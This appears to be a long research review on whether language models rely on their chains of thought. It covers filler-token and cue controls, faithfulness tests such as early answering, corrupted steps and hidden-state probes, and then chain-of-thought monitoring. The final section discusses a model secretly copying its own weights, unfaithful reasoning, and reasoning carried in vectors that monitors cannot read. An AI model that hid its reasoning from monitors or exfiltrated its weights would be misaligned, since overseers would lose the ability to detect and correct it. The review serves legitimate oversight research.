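A drop in accuracy with thinking off may mean that the model had been working something out in its text, but there are three other possible causes. Extra tokens give a model more computation, whatever the words are. The text may serve as a reminder or describe the question more clearly, without containing any calculation. Or the model may perform below its ability with thinking off, because its developer trained that mode poorly or because the test puts it in an unfamiliar situation. A control experiment can test for each of these causes.

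### More tokens mean more computation

Researchers can test whether extra computation explains a gap by replacing the chain of thought (CoT) with an equal number of filler tokens and measuring accuracy again.

In theory, filler can give a model only part of the computational power that a CoT does. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes filler as widening parallel computation without adding the depth that a CoT adds. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth with enough filler can solve the problems in TC0 and no others, so it should be unable to solve tasks that require many serial steps.

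Early experiments found no benefit from filler in ordinary language models. Newer models do benefit, though unevenly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on three synthetic tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to answer directly. The researchers tried 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, lists of animals and rows of dots, and used the same text of each kind for every question. The table gives some of the results for one filler, counting from 1 to 100.

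| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 points from filler text. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is unreliable. Its provider does not allow prefilled answers, so the researchers asked the model to write the filler itself. They discarded the outputs in which it wrote out reasoning, about 90% of the total, and the problems that remained were probably the easier ones.

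A researcher who tries only one kind of filler could easily draw the wrong conclusion. All 17 fillers helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped it with arithmetic, where it could solve few of the problems even without filler. Lists of animals or fruits cut the multiplication accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs.

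A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model was silently working on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without solved examples, including a condition in which the filler positions were blocked from attending to anything earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. Almost the whole gain remained, although the model could not have used the blocked positions to work on the question. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention. Opus 4.5's results on multiplication are more consistent with silent work, since it gained 8.9 points from filler placed after the question and only 1.6 from filler placed before it, when there was no question yet to work on.

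*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives much stronger evidence of silent computation in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task defines several variables in terms of one another and asks for a value that depends on them. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's accuracy on a slightly easier version from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on a task that asks for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2.

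They then looked for the intermediate values in the models' hidden states, the numbers each layer computes at each position. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the tokens it most strongly predicts. In the atomic number task, the first number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

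To recover these values without knowing them in advance, the team gave another language model, acting as a judge, the 50 highest-ranked tokens for each question but not the question itself. The better of the two judges tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, included the intermediate values in its top two guesses 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens 35% to 85% of the time. These rates cover only questions that the models answered correctly.

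A value could be present in the hidden states without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested this by copying the stored states at the filler positions from one question to another. In both questions the model had to add the same number to a fact, but the facts differed, such as the ages at which two people died. With 100 dots of filler, DeepSeek V3 answered the second question with the first question's answer in 13% of cases. In most of the other cases, that answer became much more likely. So the model's answer depended at least partly on what it had computed over the dots.

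On the equations, the intermediate values formed in the same order across layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions, so the computation did not look like a written derivation. This is a visual comparison on one task, but it fits the theory that filler adds width and not depth. Baherwani and colleagues also note that their gains from filler are small compared with those from a real CoT on the same problems.

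On questions that need no intermediate steps, filler text can account for most of the accuracy gap between thinking on and off. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked hybrid models for single facts, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Contents of the thinking block | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
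|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

With one attempt per question, the repeated phrase produced 77% of the gain on the first benchmark and 87% on the second. It did less well with many attempts per question. No length of filler matched real thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

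### Text that works as a cue

The rest of the gain on these factual questions came from what the model wrote, although the questions required no calculation. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts mentioned in the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking off. The model was considerably more accurate with these facts than with filler of similar length.

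One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. The model named the wrong king with thinking off, and named the seventh with filler. It answered correctly when given a list of the earlier kings from its own thinking. A model can evidently store a fact but fail to retrieve it until related facts are in its context. Thinking can therefore produce an accuracy gap on questions of pure recall, even though the text contains no intermediate results from which the answer is calculated.

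In image generation, a chain of thought seems to work almost entirely as a description. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied BAGEL, a model that can write a thinking block before it draws. The prompts described an object without naming it, and another model scored each image from 0 to 2. They changed only the contents of the block, keeping the prompts and random seeds the same.

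| Contents of the thinking block | Average length in words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant prose | 139 | −0.05 |
| The model's own reasoning | 131 | +0.40 |
| The model's own name for the object | 8 | +0.20 |
| One descriptive sentence from an unrelated language model | 30 | +0.34 |

On the same prompts, the single sentence did about as well as BAGEL's own reasoning (a difference of 0.04, with a standard error of 0.04). Irrelevant prose of the same length added nothing, so extra tokens don't explain the gain. The benefit came from identifying the object. Writing down the name BAGEL itself gave the object added 0.33 when the name was right and 0.05 when it was wrong. On prompts that BAGEL already drew well without a thinking block, its reasoning added nothing.

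These results may not apply to language models. An image generator passes its CoT to a component that learned to draw from captions, whereas a language model reads its CoT the same way it reads everything else it has written. Xu and colleagues also point out that they measured how useful the text was once it had been written. A model might need several steps of inference to work out which animal a riddle describes, even though the drawing component needs only the animal's name.

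Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, ran a related test on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. They gave a model a finished chain of thought, either intact or scrambled, and asked for the answer. The table shows one of their eight set-ups, which used 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Text supplied before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
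| All the words in random order | 69.6% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Whole sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| The original CoT | 84.2% |

The words of the reasoning still gave more than half of the benefit when their order was scrambled. Removing every sentence that stated the answer made almost no difference, so the model was not simply copying it. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same subject gave almost no gain, so the words that helped were specific to the reasoning about that question.

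This doesn't show that the reasoning was only a cue when the model wrote it. A shuffled solution to the bottle problem would still contain 168 and 159, which someone had to work out. Wang and Wei tested how a model reads a finished CoT, where it can use the results in any order. When a model writes a CoT, it often needs the first result to produce the second.

Replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning about a different question is a stricter control than replacing it with filler, because the text keeps the style and vocabulary of real reasoning. Two studies did this during training. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained some models to find paths through mazes using reasoning that belonged to other mazes. These models did about as well as normally trained models on familiar kinds of maze, and on one unfamiliar kind they found a correct path 95.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the normally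 trained models. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) did the same with school mathematics. Its models never wrote a valid derivation but still answered 82% of problems correctly on the kinds they had trained on.

A model can learn to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer well, but these results don't show what the irrelevant text contributed. The model may have used it as filler, or solved the problem directly and ignored it. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the 82% with the accuracy of a model trained to write nothing before the answer. The results also don't cover models that learned from relevant reasoning, and those models may depend on that reasoning.

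### A weak or unfamiliar thinking-off mode

An accuracy gap can also be wide because the model is less accurate with thinking off than it could be. Alibaba's experience suggests that it is hard to train one set of weights to perform well in both modes. When its Qwen team split the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 into two models in July 2025, it said that training them separately would give the best possible quality, according to a statement reproduced by the cloud company Nebius (2025). Interconnects, an AI newsletter, concluded that the benefits of training one model for both modes did not justify the difficulty.

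Junyang Lin describes the problem from inside the team in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Customers wanted the thinking-off mode to be brief, cheap and exact about format, while the thinking mode had to explore alternatives and spend many tokens on hard problems. Training on examples of both behaviours pulls a model in different directions, and Lin writes that mixing them carelessly makes both modes mediocre. The decision to split the modes was partly commercial, since many customers only wanted the cheaper one. Anthropic stayed with hybrid models and DeepSeek later adopted them, so the difficulty may be possible to overcome.

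Experiments confirm that training can greatly change the accuracy gap between thinking on and off without changing what the model can do with thinking on. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compares two ways of training a hybrid model from Qwen2.5-7B. The second used more data and taught the thinking mode first. The paper tests the resulting models on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU.

| Training method | Thinking on | Thinking off | Mode gap | Average tokens, thinking off |
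|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes mixed together | 84.7% | 81.0% | 3.7 points | 2,014 |
| Thinking first, then both | 84.7% | 60.6% | 24.1 points | 957 |

The gap grew by 20 points because the second model reasoned less in its thinking-off replies, as the researchers intended. On MATH500, however, the second method also roughly halved the length of those replies, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

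Factors other than length also matter. Giving each mode its own feed-forward weights raised Qwen3-4B's thinking-off accuracy on AIME 2024 by 9 points and seems to have helped Qwen2.5-7B even more. With thinking off, the Qwen2.5-7B version with separate weights scored 83.2% on MATH500 and an ordinary hybrid scored 63.6%, though both wrote about 600 tokens per problem. Wang and colleagues say they trained both models on identical data. But the ordinary model's accuracy and reply length match, to two decimal places, figures the team had published earlier for a model trained on a different dataset. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore come from the training data.

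Forcing a direct answer adds the problem of unfamiliarity. The simplest remedy is to put solved examples in the prompt, each with a question followed immediately by its answer. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-397B to multiply four-digit numbers directly, it scored 0.0% without examples and 90.6% with ten. Ten examples cannot teach a model to multiply, so it must already have had the ability. Measured without the examples, the direct-answer gap could have come out close to 100 points, nearly all of it spurious. (Through a commercial service, the same model scored 99.3% with examples, so the way a model is hosted matters too.)

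Qwen3.5-397B scored only 0.9% on the nested arithmetic with the same ten-example format. Unfamiliarity with direct answers is unlikely to explain that score, because the format worked well for multiplication. The model may really need to write the steps, or it may never have practised doing them without writing them down.

Training a copy of the model to answer directly would help separate those two possibilities. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on GSM8K when fine-tuned to write its steps and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the answer. Practice at direct answers evidently didn't remove the gap. But the training method matters. Baherwani and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a model scored over 50% on GSM8K with no written steps, after training that removed the steps a few at a time.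 If a trained model still fails, that is evidence but not proof that the task needs writing, because another training method might succeed.

Unfamiliarity can also distort the filler test. A model may do better whenever its thinking block contains any text, because it has had more practice in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues checked for this by comparing a block that repeated "Let me think." with one that contained it only once. Both versions ran in thinking mode and neither had useful content, but the longer one consistently did better, so the length of the filler itself mattered.

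### Which control to run

Solved examples are easy to add and should be the first control, because every other control needs a fair direct-answer score as its baseline. For example, a model might score 20% when forced to answer directly, 35% with ten examples, 42% with examples and filler, and 80% with thinking on. Of the 60-point gap, 15 points come from unfamiliarity with answering directly, and filler can make up another 7. The remaining 38 points depend on what the model writes, or on practice that only training could provide. This division is approximate, since a model could gain from the same extra computation in more than one way.

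| Control | If accuracy stays near the direct-answer score | If accuracy rises towards the thinking-on score |
|---|---|---|
| **Filler of equal length**, in several kinds, plus one very short version | Extra positions alone don't explain the gap. If accuracy falls below the direct-answer score, the filler may have disrupted the answer format. | The model doesn't need the content of its reasoning. If the short version works equally well, the cause is the mode and not the computation. |
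| **Unrelated reasoning**, taken from another question and of equal length | The text has to concern this question, as a cue or as a calculation. A wrong answer copied from the other question would give the same result, so the researcher should check for that. | The style of reasoning or the extra positions are enough. |
| **A separately trained direct-answer model**, from the same starting weights | Lack of practice is a less likely cause, and the case for needing written steps is stronger. | The task doesn't require writing, although the original model may still depend on it. |
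| **Few-shot direct answers**, with about ten solved examples in the prompt | An unfamiliar format probably isn't the cause. Poor training still could be. | Much of the original gap came from the way the researcher asked for the answer. |

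## Testing whether the written steps determine the answer

A large accuracy gap shows that thinking helps a model on average over a set of questions, but not that a particular chain of thought (CoT) produced the answer that follows it. In the worked example with 200 questions, the model answered 90 correctly in both modes, and on those it may have used the CoT or ignored it. On the 70 it answered correctly only with thinking on, the CoT may have led to the correct answer, but perhaps only one of its steps mattered. Researchers test this by altering the CoT and checking whether the answer changes.

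### Four early tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced most of the tests now in use. It tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's CoTs were short, averaging about four sentences.

Early answering means cutting the chain of thought off after each sentence and making the model answer from what is left. If the model already gives the same answer as it does after the full chain of thought, the remaining sentences did not change the answer.

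The researchers also had another language model rewrite one sentence in the CoT to contain an error, and the tested model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the population with at least four. The model's original CoT reached the right answer, 7.2%. When the error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

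The other two tests checked whether the CoT helps for reasons unrelated to the text's apparent meaning. In the first, a language model paraphrased the beginning of the CoT without seeing the question, to test whether the wording hid a code containing the useful information, and accuracy hardly changed. In the second, replacing the CoT with rows of dots gave no improvement over a direct answer, although some newer models do benefit from such filler.

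The table compares the gain from a CoT with the results of the first two tests. The sensitivity scores show roughly how often the final answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text. A score of 0 would mean that the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Gain in points | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to mistakes |
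|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
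| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, the CoT raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet the model's answers there depended on it more than its answers on any other task except AQuA. The CoT evidently changed many answers, but made them worse about as often as it made them better. Lanham and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to cutting the CoT has little to do with the gain in accuracy. Across all eight tasks, however, the two have a correlation of about 0.7, almost entirely because AQuA is highest on both. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −0.1. A very large gain may therefore go with high sensitivity, but a small gain doesn't indicate whether sensitivity is high or low.

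These tests need many runs, so the team compared models of different sizes using a measure that needs fewer, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a CoT. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, which suggested that larger models rely less on their written reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in some other model families but doubt that comparing answers with and without CoT measures reliance on it at all. A weak model may choose the same letter whatever the question, and so give the same answer in both modes. After they corrected for this, how often a model kept its answer was closely correlated with its accuracy (R² = 0.74). This is partly because a model that is 95% accurate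 in both modes must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions, whether or not it uses its CoT.

A simpler version of the filler test has a similar weakness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes replacing the whole CoT with a single ellipsis and counting the CoT as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. The model is then in effect answering directly, so the test can show that it could have reached its answer without the CoT, but not whether it used the CoT when it had one.

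### Corrupting one step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu developed the mistake test further in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They used questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had the model continue from there. Asking for the answer in a separate turn could have led the model to start again from the question.

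For example, the original step might say that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more and has 8. The corrupted step says that she buys 7 more and has 12. The model can then do one of three things:

- ignore the change and write that she has 8 apples (bypass)
- point out that the question says 3, and return to 8 (self-correction)
- continue with 12 and give a wrong answer (error propagation)

On GSM8K, the corruptions changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they were verbal, such as statements that confidently asserted a wrong answer or ruled out the right one.

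| Benchmark | Gemma's normal accuracy | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The error propagation figures are the most reliable because they depend mainly on whether the final answer was wrong. Among continuations that recovered the right answer, the split between bypass and self-correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that labelled them. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of those instructions.

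Even the 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because two people who checked a sample of the labels found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. In a small random sample, they measured error propagation at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. They measured 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks did not change.

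The pattern also appears within MMLU, where the format and types of corruption are the same throughout. Errors carried through in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, and in 52.2% on college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate.

### Separating difficulty from the type of corruption

GSM8K was both the easiest benchmark and the only one with numerical corruptions, so either fact could explain its low rate of error propagation. Jia and Mu therefore tried verbal corruptions on GSM8K and numerical ones on multistep arithmetic, a task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the rate for each combination.

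| Corruption | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of corruption carried through more often on the harder task. The size of a numerical change made almost no difference, and adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as more than doubling it. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8%.

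That split makes the type of corruption look less important than it is. The regression measures difficulty by ranking four groups of tasks, so anything else that differs between the groups also counts as difficulty. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number did 46 points more damage than a false assertion. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, numerical corruptions carried through slightly less often than verbal ones, perhaps because the model didn't need the altered numbers. A corruption test can therefore miss reasoning the model needs if it alters a part that the answer doesn't depend on.

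Error propagation can also overstate how much of its reasoning a model does in its text, because a model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident assertion. In an extreme case, Jia and Mu inserted assertions of a wrong answer into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K solutions, and the model wrote nothing more 97.7% of the time, apparently because it took the assertion for its final answer. They left this result out of their main comparison. With their standard corruptions, Llama followed the same general pattern as Gemma but at higher rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard.

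The differences were smaller in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. Errors carried through in 2.7% of its continuations on MMLU, 5.1% on GSM8K and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Its accuracy on those benchmarks was 52.4%, 38.5% and 20.2%, so errors still carried through more often where its accuracy was lower. The low MMLU figure fits this pattern, although Jia and Mu describe it as a break.

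They attribute the low rates to the model having learned in training to check its work. But they corrupted only the steps in the reply, after the thinking block had ended. A simpler explanation is that the model could have copied the right result from the intact thinking block, if that was still in the context. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model needed the thinking block to reach its answer.

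### Why corrupted steps rarely matter on GSM8K

Gemma bypassed 94.5% of the corrupted steps on GSM8K, even though written steps bring some of their largest gains there. Both results can be true because the model could keep writing after the corruption.

In the earlier bottle problem, the plan was (14 × 12 − 9) / 3. If a researcher changes the first step to "14 × 12 = 186", the question still contains 14 and 12, so the model may be able to redo the multiplication without writing it out and continue with "168 − 9 = 159" and "159 / 3 = 53". It has then bypassed the corrupted step but still written the other two. To answer directly, it would have to do all three operations without writing anything. A model can therefore depend on its CoT as a whole even though it could repair any single step.

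The study doesn't test this explanation, and one of its results seems to count against it. If the model protects the answer by recomputing in the remaining steps, errors should carry through less often when more steps remain. They carried through in 19.7% of continuations with one or two steps left and 41.0% of those with nine or more. But these figures combine easy and hard tasks, so they don't show whether the explanation holds for GSM8K.

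A researcher could test whether the written steps determine the answer by corrupting a step and forcing an answer immediately, which leaves the model no room to recompute in writing. The researcher could also alter several steps so that they all agree with the error. Jia and Mu expect that this could increase error propagation and propose it as the next experiment.

### Reading the answer from hidden states

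Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model while it is still writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's hidden states. They trained probes for two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared them with a language model that read only the text.

A probe that used one token at a time was right only 31.85% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, little better than guessing among four options. A probe that could combine information from all the tokens so far reached 87.98%, averaged over positions in the chain of thought. The same design reached only 28.24% when trained on random labels, so the probe had not learned to answer the questions by itself.

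The team then measured the difference in how the probe's and the text reader's accuracy changed over the CoT. A value near 0 means that the two rose together. The value for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. This fits the team's finding that the text reader lags further behind the probe on MMLU than on harder questions. Part of that lag must come from the text reader's instructions to give no prediction when in doubt.

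Stopping early confirmed that much of the text was unnecessary on average. The researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, then used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the model's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

An answer that the probe can predict early may still change. In one question about Python, the probe's confidence was about 90% for the answer that would be right in an older version of the language. At step 38 the text turned to Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. Passages in which DeepSeek-R1 appeared to reconsider or correct itself were also about half as common in CoTs where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. This suggests that many of those passages reflected real uncertainty, although their timing did not reliably match shifts in the probe's confidence.

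### Probes compared with early answering

The direct-answer gap compares a model's accuracy when it answers with no CoT and when it answers after its full CoT. Early answering also cuts the CoT off at points in between, which shows where in the text the answer changes.

Early answering needs no training data, but it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation by ending its reasoning abruptly. In the smallest model Boppana and colleagues tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters, probes predicted the final answer much better than forced answers did. In the large models, neither method was always better. When the two disagreed early in the reasoning on MMLU questions, the forced answer more often matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer, while the probe more often matched GPT-OSS's. Probes also require access to hidden states, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

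A probe can identify the option a model is about to name even if the model hasn't chosen it, because the hidden states must contain what the model needs to write the name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers. At the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the guessing rate of 18.6%. The probe also couldn't predict the final answer 16 tokens before the model stated it in its conclusion, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

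The order was reversed when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with thinking on. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, even before it had mentioned any. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's answer, not computing the correct one. This supports the finding in *Reasoning Theater* that answers on MMLU can be readable early. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and type of probe together, so they can't tell which change caused the reversal.

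As with the values computed over filler, an answer that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does, so researchers also alter the hidden states. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for the final answer in the hidden states at the last token before the CoT begins and tries to steer the model by changing those states. In a different experiment, Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether a corrupted step would lead to a wrong answer. Pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions changed at most about a quarter of those outcomes.

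Han and colleagues also replaced the hidden states just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. This changed the next name the model wrote in 70% of cases, but almost never changed its final answer. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that a model can write different words and still reach the same conclusion.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning to check the results of these tests against it. Lanham and colleagues called this a main limitation in 2023. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still calls the available measures of faithfulness proxies and recommends using more than one.

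*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several tests with human judgement. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 CoTs from four models as faithful or unfaithful, and the team measured how well each test found the unfaithful ones. Each test received an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of unfaithful CoTs it found with the share of CoTs it flagged that were unfaithful. The table averages the published scores over four models and four sets of questions.

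| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Adding mistakes | 45 |
| A language model judging the whole CoT | 62 |

The tests that alter the text did only a little better than guessing. Adding mistakes worked best on algebra problems, where each step tends to depend on the one before, and reached 66.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Shen and colleagues conclude that such tests are informative only when they alter a step that matters to the answer. This agrees with the results on multistep arithmetic.

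The comparison is not quite fair to these tests. The experts could see only the text, so they looked for signs such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations, which a language model reading the text can also look for. A model's answer might not depend on a sensible CoT, and early answering could detect this where the experts would find nothing wrong. Low scores therefore show that the tests' results differ from careful readers' judgments, and it isn't always clear which are right.

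*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead tested whether several automatic measures would rank two models in the correct order, which was known from how openly each model acknowledged what had influenced it. All the measures differed significantly between the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor reason to trust such a measure.

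A single altered CoT is weak evidence too. A model that samples its words can change its answer by chance, so the researcher should have it continue several times from both the original and the corrupted step and compare how often each answer occurs. Bürger and colleagues similarly say that experiments that alter the question can show how often a detail influenced a model's answers, but not whether it influenced one particular answer.

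### Reading the gap and the sensitivity together

The accuracy gap and the sensitivity to altered steps are most useful together. The interpretations below assume that the altered steps were relevant to the answer, and that the controls for format and for poor training of the thinking-off mode showed no problem.

| | Answers often change when steps are altered | Answers rarely change when steps are altered |
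|---|---|---|
| **Large gap** | The model probably needs its written steps and uses their content, as on AQuA. If the altered text asserts an answer, the model may just be accepting the assertion. | The model may be recomputing the altered steps, as it probably does on GSM8K, or gaining from extra tokens whatever they say. Forcing an answer right after the corruption tests for recomputing, and filler tests for the effect of extra tokens. |
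| **No gap** | The model uses its written steps, but they don't make it more accurate overall. It may be relying on steps it doesn't need, or gains and losses may cancel out, as they seem to on LogiQA. Comparing the modes question by question helps to tell these apart. | If accuracy is high in both modes, as on ARC Easy, the reasoning is probably decorative. If the model fails in both modes, the result says little about whether written steps could help. |

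## From needed reasoning to monitorable reasoning

If a model needs its written reasoning, the text must contain something the model goes on to use. That part of the text may have nothing to do with any misconduct, so the need alone doesn't ensure that an observer could detect misconduct by reading it. Korbak and colleagues nevertheless argue that the most dangerous behaviour will usually be visible in the written reasoning. Later experiments support some parts of their argument and weaken others.

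### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. A transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only if it writes intermediate results in its chain of thought (CoT).
2. People can read that text by default.
3. The gravest misconduct, such as secretly copying the model's own weights to an outside computer, requires long reasoning of this kind.
4. A model that attempts it will therefore write reasoning that gives it away to a monitor.

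A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the CoT and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the response, replace it or examine it more closely.

The claim about dependent steps comes from the serial-depth argument, so it fails for a model that can pass intermediate results forward in a form other than text. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once, then revises it over up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the draft and a set of vectors that nobody can read directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) estimates the longest chain of computation that could run without passing through anything readable. If the vectors count as unreadable, the chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in the ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same base design.

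Engels and colleagues then restricted each vector to the information in its eight most likely tokens, and the model's scores on mathematics, programming and science did not fall. If people can make sense of those tokens, the ratio drops to 1.1. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. But Engels and colleagues warn that these results depend on how Google designed and trained this model, and that a later model could be much harder to read.

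The claim that people can read the text rests on pretraining, in which models learn from human writing and so pick up a strong habit of using words as people do. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this claim on five reasoning models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They took correct answers to difficult questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the chains of thought for legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Average legibility ranged from 97% to almost 100%, and average coverage from 95% to 99%.

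These scores fit the argument, but they don't test its conclusion. A CoT can contain a complete and readable derivation while the model's answer also depends on something it leaves out. Emmons and colleagues say their scores don't measure whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, or how the text would hold up if the model tried to evade a monitor. Newer models' CoTs may also be harder to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents, which printed plain-language versions beside CoT extracts, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

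Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think misconduct that involves planning ahead and avoiding detection probably does. But as people trust AI systems with more important tasks, some harmful acts will take little thought. An agent that already controls a company's payments, for example, could send money to the wrong account in a single step.

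### Necessity and propensity

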